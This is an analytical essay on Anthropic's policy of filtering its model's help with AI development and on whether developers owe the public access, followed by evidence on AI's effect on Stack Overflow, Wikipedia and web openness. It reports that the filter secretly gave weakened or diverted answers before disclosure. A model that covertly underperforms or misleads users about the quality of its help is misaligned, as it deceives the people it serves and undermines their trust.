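Anthropic's reason for the limit comes from section 6.1 of its *Risk Report*, published in February 2026. There it argued that a company can keep the direct risks of its own models low and still make the world more dangerous, because its work may help other developers build equally powerful systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". In June it also justified using a filter, on the grounds that its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop those most willing to break it.

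That last step is sound. A clause in the terms of service will not deter a company that opens accounts under false names, as Anthropic says three Chinese developers did. The earlier steps are less secure. In February Anthropic listed several ways it might be speeding up other developers. They might distil its models, obtain leaked trade secrets, or work out promising methods by studying what it had released. Its commercial success might also attract investment to the whole industry, and its demand for computing power might lead suppliers to build more.

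The list does not mention customers asking Claude to help them write training software, which is what the filter is meant to stop. Anthropic explained the connection in the original June card, where it cited the ability of recent models to "accelerate their own development". But the filter does nothing about the investment that Anthropic's success attracts, and a successful launch of Fable 5 would presumably attract more.

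Anthropic also said in February that it wasn't obvious whether speeding up AI development raised or lowered the risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and less time for governments to regulate. But it might preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. It might also bring highly advanced AI before computer hardware becomes plentiful enough for progress to speed up even more, and while developers still use something like today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals.

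Someone who is unsure whether faster AI progress is bad in general can still support the limit because they think it is bad to help a company that takes no precautions. But this argument supports restricting only careless developers, and the filter can't exempt those who take as much care as Anthropic does. It responds to the subject of a request, so a university group with strict safeguards triggers it just as a reckless start-up would.

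Anthropic gave another reason after the protests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quoted a spokesperson who said the United States and its allies led in advanced chips and the software that runs them. The safeguards were meant to stop adversaries from eroding that lead, for instance by using Claude to optimise their own chips. This reason explains the inclusion of chip design better than the February argument does. It doesn't explain why the filter should also apply to an American laboratory, unless Anthropic can't reliably tell who is behind an account.

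In the same card, Anthropic judged that the underlying model was not close to replacing the company's research staff and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reached a conclusion consistent with this. Mowshowitz saw a tension between that judgement and a limit designed to stop the model from speeding up rivals. The judgement and the limit are compatible, since a tool can save an engineer many hours without replacing her, but they show that Anthropic applied a much lower threshold to other people's use than to its own.

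### The cost to outside researchers

Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert accepted that the limit would affect few people, but thought those few mattered because they included researchers who study AI and spread its benefits outside the leading companies. He regarded that work as crucial to keeping AI safe. He argued that if these researchers could not trust the best model in their own field, they would need models they could inspect and alter themselves.

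In posts that Goldman quoted, Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, imagined Fable 5 refusing to help someone working on AI for cancer and "becoming a bit dumb" when asked about AI for Alzheimer's disease. He believed that concentrating such abilities slowed science and was bad for humanity overall.

His examples probably overstate the reach of this limit. Anthropic said that the limit narrowly targeted frontier language models and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Someone who trains a small model to read brain scans doesn't ordinarily need to design a chip or coordinate thousands of chips. But a group training a very large model on medical records might need the same training infrastructure as a company building a chatbot, and a filter could easily mistake the group's work for the company's, especially after Anthropic made the filter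 broader. The separate biology filter was likely to affect medical researchers more often than this one.

Mowshowitz defended the limit by arguing that Anthropic was never going to offer the public the unfiltered model, so the alternative to Fable 5 with filters was Opus 4.8 for everything. Opus 4.8 remained available on the same conditions as before. Compared with that alternative, a researcher who sometimes gets Opus 4.8 loses nothing and gains Fable 5 for the rest of her work.

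This argument works well for cybersecurity, because Anthropic had already kept a similar model from the public over cybersecurity risks. It is weaker for AI development. Anthropic did list the limit among the safeguards that allowed it to release Fable 5, but it also said it was uncertain how severe the risk was. It might well have released the model without the limit, in which case AI researchers did lose something. Safety aside, Mowshowitz also thought it reasonable, legally and otherwise, for a company to stop customers from using its product to build competing ones.

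### Anthropic's own use and Howard's proposal

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit research group fast.ai, objected to the unequal treatment in a post that Goldman quoted. He wrote that Anthropic already had the leading model and was letting itself use that model for frontier research while obstructing anyone else who tried. As a result, he argued, the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

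Anthropic openly reported "extensive internal use" of the model before release, including in an investigation into how to steer a model's behaviour. This weakens part of its stated reason for the restriction. In the June card, Anthropic said it was concerned about "accelerating the overall pace of AI development", but its own researchers contribute to that pace as directly as anyone. Its exemption makes sense only if the danger depends on who is accelerating development.

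Howard proposed reversing the policy. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted him as saying that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," Howard wrote.

Requiring the developer of the leading model to abstain from using it to build other models would not necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. If Anthropic abstained and a rival used Fable 5 to build a better model, the frontier would advance and the rival would then have to abstain. Another laboratory could use the rival's model to go further still. The leader could also keep improving its systems with human researchers and weaker models. A company might even avoid the rule by not releasing its best model, since nobody could then rank it.

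Howard's proposal would still prevent the leading company from using its best model to build the next one and pulling steadily further ahead. That would help if the main danger is that one company becomes too powerful, a danger Anthropic's policy makes worse. But the proposal would also let every careless developer use the strongest available tool, which is what Anthropic says it fears. Each policy guards against only one of these dangers, so neither would satisfy someone worried about both.

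If the overall pace of AI development were the main worry, Anthropic could apply the limit to itself as well as to its customers, but it has said it won't slow down alone. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* describes a 4 June essay in which Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. The company wanted any slowdown to be coordinated worldwide so that the "least cautious" developers could not catch up. This is a serious reason not to pause, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than the developers who would overtake it, and Anthropic is poorly placed to judge that.

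### Safety and competition as motives

The evidence points to both motives. Four months before it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote about its safety concerns about helping less careful developers, so it didn't invent them to justify the filter. Five days before the release, it also called for a coordinated slowdown.

Some facts support the view that the limit is meant to restrict competition. It enforces a clause that already protected Anthropic's business, and it applies to careful rivals as well as careless ones but exempts Anthropic. Goldman reported that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier, which gave it a reason to impress investors, though any successful launch would have helped with that.

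Section 7.6 of the revised card examines whether the hidden system had harmed the model's own welfare, and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress. Its heading calls the limit "our competitive use safeguards". Critics can fairly say that this is how a company describes a commercial protection. But the phrase could also mean safeguards against competitive use, which describes what customers are doing and leaves open why Anthropic wants to stop it. The phrase is weak evidence about motive, and weaker than the exemption for Anthropic itself.

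A rule can benefit its author and still be good, so mixed motives don't settle whether the limit is justified. But because the motives are mixed, the safety argument should be strong enough without the commercial one, and so far it isn't. Anthropic was unsure how serious the danger was, and its filter can't distinguish the developers Anthropic fears from the rest. The commercial argument doesn't depend on a serious danger or a precise filter, so it better explains the current policy. Anthropic could strengthen the safety argument by lifting the limit for developers whose safeguards an independent body had checked.

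### Whether the limit still applies

The limit was still in place in the next version, Fable 5.1, although a reader could easily miss it. In the introduction to that model's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, Anthropic gave biology and cybersecurity as examples of the subjects its safeguards covered and did not mention AI development. But in a footnote to section 6.4.9, on how fallback affects the model's behaviour, Anthropic said it had tested fallback to Opus 5, a newer model than the previous fallback, for requests blocked as "AI R&D-related".

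AI researchers also seem to have no way to get an exemption from the restriction. Anthropic described verification programmes for people in the life sciences and cybersecurity, but none for people who build AI. In the audit that tested fallback, Anthropic also ran Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted customers, with only the cybersecurity filters switched off.

It is harder to say whether other developers have a similar limit. OpenAI, Google and xAI also have no-competition clauses, but these don't show that the companies divert or weaken answers about training a model. Their silence wouldn't prove that they don't, because, as Forethought observes, outsiders would find it very hard to detect a hidden change that affected only a few users.

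### The limit and the four-part test

The limit on AI development does not meet the strict test for enclosure, because Fable 5 was not generally available before 9 June and the limit applied from the day it was released. Researchers could still use Opus 4.8, read the same papers and run the same open-source training software. Customers under the hidden version of the limit had good reason to complain that they had not consented, since few of them can have known that they were paying for weakened answers, but their complaint was about a private service rather than the commons.

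The hidden version could also have damaged a commons if volunteers who maintain open-source training software had asked Fable 5 for help and added its weakened code to a shared project. None of the critics reported such a case, and Anthropic announced within about a day that it would end the secrecy. If this had happened, the damaged project would still have belonged to its users, because Anthropic would not have gained control of it.

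The AI researchers' grievance is closer to that of the would-be tutors. Anthropic built Claude using research that others had published, including Google's paper on the Transformer, and it now limits how much Claude can help people doing the same kind of research. Whether that is unfair depends on whether a company that learns from open work owes anything to the people who produced it.

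## Whether models built from shared knowledge owe access in return

Many critics believe that AI developers owe the public something for the knowledge they used. Williams comes close to a full argument for this, though he complains more about profit than about refused access. An argument for access would run as follows:

1. Most of a frontier model's value comes from knowledge that other people shared.
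2. The developer excludes people from that value.
3. Anyone who takes from a shared stock has a duty to give something back.
4. What developers return at present does not meet that duty.
5. Therefore developers wrong the public when they exclude people from their models.

The argument is moral, not legal. "That which is legal may still be unjust," as Williams puts it, so a developer could win every copyright case and still owe something.

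### How much of the value is shared

The cost estimate Williams cites is cautious, since its assumptions understate the cost of creating the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by a factor of 400. But production cost is still a poor measure of value. He also observes that rival companies all train on the same public collections, such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. This is better evidence of how heavily they depend on shared work.

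It also counts against him, because if every developer has the same text, the text can't be why customers pay for one model when they could download another for free. They pay for the difference, which has to come from computing power, training methods, skilled staff or the private data that companies spend more and more to create.

There is no obvious way to divide a model's value among the public text, chips, algorithms and engineers' labour that go into it. All four are necessary, so if an input's contribution is whatever value would be lost without it, each contributes 100% and the shares add up to 400%. The economist Lloyd Shapley's rule avoids this by adding the inputs one at a time, crediting each with the value it adds, and averaging the results over every possible order. The model has no value until the last input is added, so that input gets all the credit. Each input is last in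 a quarter of the orders, so each gets 25%. That share is the same whether the chips cost a thousand dollars or ten billion, but it falls to 20% if someone counts engineers and human reviewers as two inputs.

The algorithms and engineering that developers supply also draw on shared knowledge. The algorithms include published research such as Google's Transformer paper, and the engineers learned much of their skill from textbooks and open code. Deleting one person's forum posts from the training data would barely change a model, but the model could not exist without everyone's writing combined. The contributors therefore have a large claim as a group but almost none individually, and any debt is more plausibly owed to the public, or to institutions such as Wikipedia, than to each writer.

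Developers might appeal to the English philosopher John Locke, whose *Second Treatise* (1689) credits labour with nine-tenths of the value of useful products, and perhaps ninety-nine hundredths. But Locke was comparing labour with soil, which supplied "almost worthless Materials", and training text is itself the product of labour. When he lists the work that goes into a loaf of bread, he includes the people who trained the oxen and dug the iron for the plough. The writers of training text are more like these workers than like the soil. The ox trainers' work doesn't give them a right to the bread, but somebody presumably paid them, while developers paid most of the writers nothing.

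The first premise is easier to defend if it is only that frontier models could not exist without shared knowledge. This is true and enough to start the argument, but it doesn't determine how much a developer owes.

### What excluded people lose

In the second premise, "that value" could mean the knowledge in the sources or the usefulness of the model. Nobody has lost the knowledge, because the sources are still open, and a model sometimes spreads it further. Molly White, who writes a technology newsletter, asks in *Wait, not like that* whether it matters if a child learns that carbon dioxide traps heat from ChatGPT rather than from Wikipedia's site. White thinks the real danger is that AI companies will exhaust the projects that made the knowledge free.

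Much of what a model learns consists of patterns across millions of documents, and nobody can read the whole public web. A critic could therefore argue that being able to read the sources is less useful than it seems. But these patterns were just as inaccessible before anyone trained a model, and others who can afford the chips can still extract them from the same text.

The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Developers exclude some people from a new good made partly from shared knowledge. How much people lose depends on the restriction. A student in an unsupported country gets no access, while a biologist may lose only the model's best answers about biology.

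### The scholar and the library

Suppose a scholar learns from a public library and then charges for advice. Hardly anyone thinks she must give the advice away. She may owe her sources credit, and perhaps owe the library a donation when it needs repairs. If an AI developer owes more than she does, there must be a relevant difference between their cases.

The scale of use makes some difference to what a company owes. One reader costs a library very little, but AI companies' automated traffic puts a heavy load on Wikipedia's servers, and White points out that the Wikimedia projects have to pay for the bandwidth and for engineers to manage it. A company that causes this expense should cover it. It owes the money because of the expense, not because it learned from the material, just as a scholar who damaged a library's property would owe for the repairs.

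Scale also brings power, because a single company with a model trained on the whole library can set terms for a great many people, whereas a million scholars who have each read part of it compete with one another. That is a reason to limit the company's power, but it would be equally strong if the company had written all the training text itself.

With automation, limited working hours are no longer a reason not to share knowledge. This makes a duty to share easier to fulfil, but it doesn't explain why there is such a duty.

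The best case for the third premise starts from the idea that a commons needs a mutual commitment between the people who produce work and the people who reuse it. *How to Keep the Internet Human* (2026), a talk from Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the free licences of that name, argues that people stop wanting to share without such a commitment. The talk also warns against assuming that whatever copyright allows is moral. Someone who uses facts that others gathered can treat those people badly even though nobody owns the facts.

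Downes quotes the principle that anyone who benefits from the commons and is able to give back should do so, but he argues that sharing on those terms isn't sharing at all. He doesn't want his own sharing to create an obligation for anyone, and he thinks that expecting a return turns a commons into a marketplace. Some defenders of open access have a similar worry about institutions. The Scholarly Kitchen's *What AI Asks of Open Access* (2026) reports that Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance thinks libraries betray their values when they demand compensation for the use of their collections.

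Downes is right about single gifts. A man who gives away a bicycle can't later claim a share of what the new owner earns as a courier. But Wikipedia stays accurate only because people keep contributing, and a heavy user that never contributes is free-riding on them. This supports a duty to help with upkeep, which a company could meet without giving anyone access to a model. It doesn't support a duty to give back in proportion to the benefit.

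### Locke's proviso and Nozick's reading

Locke offers a theory of what people may take from a common stock and what they must leave. He believes that God gave the earth to everyone in common, but that each person owns their own body and therefore their own labour. By mixing that labour with something in the common, a person makes it their property. A man who gathers acorns doesn't need the consent of all mankind, because he would starve while waiting for it. But there must be "enough, and as good left in common for others", a condition known as the Lockean proviso. Someone who drinks from a river satisfies it, since he leaves a whole river for everyone else and "does as good as take nothing at all".

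Training a model on public text takes even less from others than Locke's man drinking from a river does, because all the text is still there afterwards. Locke also argues that a farmer who encloses land adds to what mankind has. If ten cultivated acres yield as much as a hundred wild ones, the farmer can live on ten and leave ninety to others. Developers could make a similar claim for a model that makes existing knowledge more useful.

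Locke made an exception for English land held in common by law or agreement. Such land belonged to a particular parish or to the country, and he held that nobody could enclose any of it without the consent of all the other commoners. Most public writing is more like the river, but software under the GPL, which people may build on only under shared terms, is closer to the parish common.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave the proviso its best-known modern form in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). He argued that taking ownership of something is illegitimate if it worsens the position of people who can no longer use it, unless the owner compensates them. In his examples, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if he had competitors until their water holes dried up. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals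 may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because other people can get the same chemicals and he hasn't deprived them of anything.

A developer is much more like the researcher than the owner of the water hole. The comparison is weakest where it depends on the materials being easy to get, which is true of public text but not of a data centre full of advanced chips. If developers bought so many chips that nobody else could train a model, they would be making a material scarce, which the researcher didn't do. The complaint would then be about chips, regardless of where the text came from.

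### Gordon and Shiffrin on intangible goods

In *A Property Right in Self-Expression* (1993), the legal scholar Wendy Gordon applied the proviso to culture and inventions. On her reading, Locke lets people profit from the common without accounting to its other owners, provided that they don't impair anyone else's use of it, waste what they take or ignore people in great need. This counts against the third premise, because it means that taking from the common creates no general debt.

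Gordon also shows how a new creation can harm people without taking anything from them. In one of her examples, an inventor makes a health-giving enzyme and a community adds it to the drinking water. Some people then lose the ability to digest carbohydrates without it, so their food is useless to them unless they can get the enzyme. In another, a mathematician's colleagues adopt Arabic numerals, and she can hardly contribute to mathematics with the Roman numerals she still has. In both cases, people have as much as before, but it is not "as good", and Gordon concludes that the creator may not deny them what they need in their new situation.

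A chemist whose rivals all use a frontier model that she can't use might have a claim of this kind. She would have to show that she is less able to use the common than if the model had never existed. Losing a grant to a faster laboratory would not be enough, but she might have a claim if nobody could do worthwhile chemistry from the open literature alone any longer. Price also matters. Gordon suggests that if the invention of the symphony made every musician $100 richer, its inventor could fairly charge composers up to $100 to use the form. By the same reasoning, a chemist who gains more from a model than she pays for it has no complaint about the price.

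The main difficulty in applying Gordon's argument here is that she mostly discusses when the law may forbid copying. She says that a right to use the common doesn't include a right to make others help. Requiring the developer to serve the chemist goes much further than letting her copy what she now depends on, though it is easier to justify the more she depends on the model.

*Intellectual Property, Independent Creation, and the Lockean Commons* (Chatterjee, 2022) sets out and partly disputes a more basic objection to private intellectual property, made by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. Locke allows private ownership because people couldn't otherwise use rival goods such as apples. Ideas are non-rival, so people can use them without anyone owning them, and Locke's reason doesn't apply. By this reasoning, a model's weights should have no owner either, though the developer could still charge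 for time on its chips, which is rival.

Chatterjee thinks this objection works against patents but not against copyright. A patent stops even someone who invents the same thing independently, while copyright stops only copying. Withholding weights is more like copyright, because it doesn't stop anyone from training an equally good model. Even if Shiffrin is right about weights, her argument shows only that the developer has no natural property right in them, not that the developer must publish them.

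### No model, or a shared model?

Much of the disagreement is about the baseline against which to compare an excluded person's position. Someone without access to a model is usually no worse off than if the model had never existed, but she is worse off than if everyone could use it.

Nozick's defence of patents uses the first comparison, on the grounds that the invention would not exist without the inventor. Lambrecht (2015), in *On water drinkers and magical springs*, replies that this confuses creating something with owning it. Some creators would do the work only in return for exclusive rights, but others would do it anyway and accept the rights if offered them. In the second case, the rights take away a freedom that people would otherwise have had.

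DeepSeek's release of R1 shows that a company will sometimes build a strong model and give away the weights, but not that anyone would fund a frontier model if its weights had to be given away. If nobody would, a shared frontier model isn't a real alternative, at least without public money.

| Baseline | What a person loses when the developer refuses her |
|---|---|
| Nobody built the model | Nothing, unless its arrival made her worse off |
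| The model exists, but the law gives nobody exclusive rights in it | The freedom to copy or reuse what reaches her, if the law forbids it |
| The model exists and everyone may use it | Access to the model |

Lambrecht prefers the middle baseline. Under it, people may use any published work they can get hold of, and authors may keep a manuscript secret or put technical locks on copies, but they can't ask the state to enforce those restrictions. He argues that a baseline must not assume that the author has a claim to the work. By the same logic, it must not assume that the public has a claim to the model, so it can't start with the model being shared. The middle baseline is therefore the fairest of the three for settling this dispute. It lets a developer withhold weights and refuse requests, but requires a justification when the law helps the developer control what people do with answers they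 already have.

Lambrecht also draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's objection to Nozick. Cohen asked why private ownership need only be better than no ownership, when some other arrangement might serve people better than either. One such arrangement would be publicly funded AI. An essay on the website Bot Populi calls for public AI infrastructure on the grounds that intellectual work is always collective. That may be a good reason for governments to build models or pay for open ones, but it doesn't show that a company wrongs people if it doesn't take on that public role.

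### What developers give back

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer limited free use of some of their models. They also publish some of their research and release some tools for anyone to use, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A free service benefits a student who couldn't pay, but it also attracts customers, and the company can withdraw it. Published research and open tools are more lasting contributions, because other people can keep using and improving them.

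AI companies and their employees also pay taxes, some of which fund universities and libraries. But these taxes can't easily count as repayment for a special debt, because other businesses, such as bakeries, pay them too. A company that makes a loss may also pay little corporate income tax.

In late 2026 developers also gave away a great deal of mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three preprints the next day because of a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026). On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper settling the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant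 subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

These papers are about as good a return to the commons as a company could make. Anyone can use a published theorem, and the developer can't later withdraw it or charge for it. But mathematicians outside the companies received answers without the means of finding more. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, as Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), but outsiders couldn't give the same model problems of their own. Checking the papers also took up other people's time. About 45% had computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which left human readers to check the rest.

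Whether all this is enough depends on what the duty is. If developers owed a share of their models' value, nobody could say whether they had paid it, because nobody can divide that value among the inputs. Adding up only the payments to authors would also leave out what users gain from the models. If the duty is to help maintain the resources developers draw on, the fourth premise is more convincing. A new theorem enriches mathematics, but it doesn't pay for Wikipedia's servers or recruit new editors. A developer can therefore be generous to one commons while neglecting another it depends on.

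### Access, payment, credit and control

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a developer could give something back without giving access. Creative Commons' *Reciprocity in the Age of AI* (2025) lists several ways to do so, including crediting sources where possible, supporting open infrastructure, helping to build shared datasets, and putting model weights or other components into the commons. The argument still needs a reason to prefer access to other ways of giving back.

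Payment fits the argument best, because running a shared resource costs money and heavy users increase that cost. *Mining the commons* proposes a levy on high-volume AI use of Wikipedia, but warns that such payments could become a form of enclosure if companies negotiated them without meaningful community oversight. White points to Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service that gives companies a separate high-volume connection to the data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) goes further, proposing a royalty on model revenues to finance a fund for the commons. The levy is easier to justify than the royalty because it charges for use, while setting a royalty rate requires an assumption about how much of a model's value comes from the commons.

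Credit can also help Wikipedia gain editors and donors, since a reader who gets an answer without a link to the site may never visit it. Developers can credit a page when the model looks it up to answer a question, though they can't say which of a trillion training words produced a particular sentence.

A share of control is harder to justify by reciprocity. In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, Huang and Siddarth (2023) propose shared ownership for people who supply data for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. That is reasonable for an identifiable group that agrees to those terms, but it would be much harder to arrange for everyone who ever posted on the web. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes giving a public trust control over important training data so that the trust can bargain with developers. But the trust would have to restrict access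 to the data, and White warns that barriers meant for AI companies also keep out the people open projects exist to serve.

The legal scholar Molly Van Houweling comes closest to deriving a duty of access from reciprocity. Creative Commons describes her view that people who extract facts and ideas from others' work have a moral responsibility to keep that knowledge available for others to extract. For a developer, this would most naturally mean not stopping people from learning from its models' outputs. The argument counts more against bans on training with outputs than against withholding weights, because people can extract knowledge from an answer without having the model's weights.

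Two narrower arguments for access remain: Gordon's argument about people whom an invention has made worse off, and Locke's duty of charity, which requires people with plenty to share with those in great need. The duty of charity might oblige a developer to let a poor country's doctors use a model during an epidemic. Both duties could give way if access created a serious danger to others, since Gordon puts the duty not to harm people ahead of most other claims. Neither argument depends on where the training data came from, so both would apply even to a developer that had written all of its training text itself.

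## Whether AI is shrinking the stock of open knowledge

Knowledge is non-rival, so an AI company can copy every page of Wikipedia without removing a word. The stock of open knowledge can still shrink in two ways. People may ask a model what they used to ask each other in public, so the old pages stay up but nobody writes new ones. Owners may also restrict material that anyone could once read or copy, to keep AI companies from using it.

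Both are happening, though less widely than the best-known figures suggest. Restrictions on the use of models cause little of either.

### Questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers post questions on the website Stack Overflow, and other programmers answer them for free. Anyone can read the answers, and AI developers have used them to train language models.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected much less. As Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, explain, the comparison sites served Russia and China, where people could not readily get ChatGPT. Six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Stack Overflow's activity had fallen by 25%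 relative to those sites.

The fall has since become much steeper. By late 2025 people were posting about 78% fewer questions than a year earlier, according to figures that Nicholas Vincent and David Pham cite in their essay *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined which questions had disappeared, using more than two million posted between 2020 and 2025. An AI system graded a random sample of 54,600 by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The decline in easy questions was concentrated in the subjects with the most existing posts, where models also had the most to learn from.

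This is what one would expect if people were asking a model instead, since beginners' questions about popular languages are the easiest for a model to answer. It also makes the loss less serious than the totals suggest, because Stack Overflow users probably answered most of those questions years ago, and their answers are still online.

The number of difficult questions has probably fallen, although Han and colleagues conclude that such questions have become more common. Their percentages are shares of a shrinking total. Difficult questions rose from 15% to 53.8% of all questions, but if the total fell by 78% in the last year alone, there are now at least a fifth fewer difficult ones. These are also the questions least likely to have an answer in the archive.

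Stack Overflow may also be losing its future experts. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research finding that newer users account for most of the decline, while experienced contributors remain active.

### Earlier decline and the evidence from Reddit

Stack Overflow was already losing questions before ChatGPT, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) points out that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites can't settle this, because anything else that affected only Stack Overflow stays in the estimate of ChatGPT's effect. Han and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on 2019 to 2022 and found no similar change, but that check covered which subjects people asked about, not how many questions they asked.

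Ibrahim and Zaki made a stricter comparison within Reddit. They compared 26 communities where people ask for facts or advice, for example about law or computer faults, with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting, where a chatbot is a poor substitute. For each group, they measured the change in posts between the first six months after ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the margin of error ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%.

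They also ran the same calculation for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. Communities for casual curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, had been shrinking at about 18% a year for at least five years before ChatGPT appeared. The 18.3% of posts they lost relative to the hobby communities afterward may therefore be a continuation of that decline, rather than a sign of people taking their questions to a chatbot.

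The number of posts could hold steady even if people wrote fewer of them and AI wrote the rest, so Ibrahim and Zaki ran an AI-text detector on 274,411 posts from before ChatGPT and from 2024–25. The share written by AI rose by only two to three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. It would have had to rise by about five points to offset even the smallest decline earlier researchers had reported for Reddit.

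The main weakness of this study is that its clearest result covers the winter and spring of 2022–23, when far fewer people used chatbots. Ibrahim and Zaki also looked at 2024–25 and found that posts in the advice communities rose 24% relative to the hobby ones. They don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT, because by then Google had licensed Reddit's content and started putting AI summaries in its search results.

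Despite Reddit's stability, AI is the most plausible cause of most of Stack Overflow's 78% fall in a single year. Even a decline as steep as the one in r/explainlikeimfive would account for less than a quarter of it. But models are unusually good at programming, so the fall doesn't show that people have stopped asking each other for help everywhere.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. The foundation arrived at this figure by reclassifying its traffic from March to August after discovering that bots built to evade detection had been counted as people, as Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* describes. It blamed AI search and social platforms for the decline, but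 a year-on-year comparison can't show how much either contributed.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates the effect of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on visits to Wikipedia. Google made the summaries standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. The study compares visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles. Visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who saw the summaries was probably larger. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern,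 2026) reports that Google disputes how the study measures search traffic.

A drop in visits to Wikipedia does not change its existing articles. However, the Wikimedia Foundation, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, worries that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors.

The evidence that AI is shrinking the stock of open knowledge is thin. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's own output lost views compared with other articles. They may also have received fewer edits, especially if they were new, but that result was inconclusive. AI may also bring in some contributors. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites research finding that language models made it easier for new editors to start but raised the standard that contributions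 had to meet. Noroozian and colleagues add that AI could translate open collections and improve their catalogues.

The cost of serving crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, is easier to establish. Noroozian and colleagues report that crawlers account for 65% of the Wikimedia projects' most expensive traffic, and that bandwidth used to download images and other media has grown 50% since January 2024. Wikipedia therefore has fewer readers and higher costs, but nobody has yet shown that the encyclopedia itself is getting worse.

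### Defensive enclosure

Macpherson of the advocacy group Public Knowledge and Tumadóttir of Creative Commons use "defensive enclosure" for the restrictions that owners impose to protect themselves from what they regard as exploitation. The simplest is a robots.txt file, in which a website's owner asks crawlers to leave certain pages alone but cannot force them to. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a report that 30% of all scrapes violated such instructions, though *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites a study in which the major AI crawlers generally obeyed them.

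The best-known measurement is *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues of the websites behind several AI training datasets. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a system for charging crawlers, restates the audit's main figures. In April 2023, almost no sites used robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. A year later, such restrictions covered more than 5% of the text in the datasets and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a widely used collection of web pages.

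More recent figures suggest that most websites remain open to at least some AI crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that only about 6% of sites blocked the crawlers that Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic use to look things up for users, while 4% blocked Google's search crawler. But more sites blocked the crawlers that gather training data, and blocking of Anthropic's ClaudeBot was still growing.

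None of this measures how much people can no longer read. A newspaper that blocks ClaudeBot may still be free to anyone with a browser. The immediate losers are researchers and web archives because, as Noroozian and colleagues warn, the same rules often block their crawlers too. Readers lose something only when the newspaper also adds a login page or a paywall. That comes close to enclosure in the strict sense, but it is the publisher who restricts access, usually to work it already owned.

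Some owners are tightening their licences instead. Tumadóttir and Pearson report in *From Signals to Infrastructure* that open-access publishers now recommend the Creative Commons licence that forbids both commercial use and the sharing of adapted versions. Hollich (2026) warns in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* that stricter licences hinder human users while doing little to prevent AI use. Such a licence would probably stop a teacher from sharing a translation of an article, but copyright exceptions in many countries may let AI developers train on the article without a licence.

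Publishers have also asked the US Congress for help. *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) describes a proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would require anyone who uses automated tools to visit websites to disclose who they are and why they want the information. Bailey and Vartanian accept that heavy scraping harms newsrooms but argue that the bill would also harm journalism. In 2022, for example, the Wall Street Journal used scraping to examine more than 31,000 financial disclosures by senior government employees and found that nearly a quarter of federal officials had traded stock in industries their agencies regulated.

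### What restrictions on models contribute

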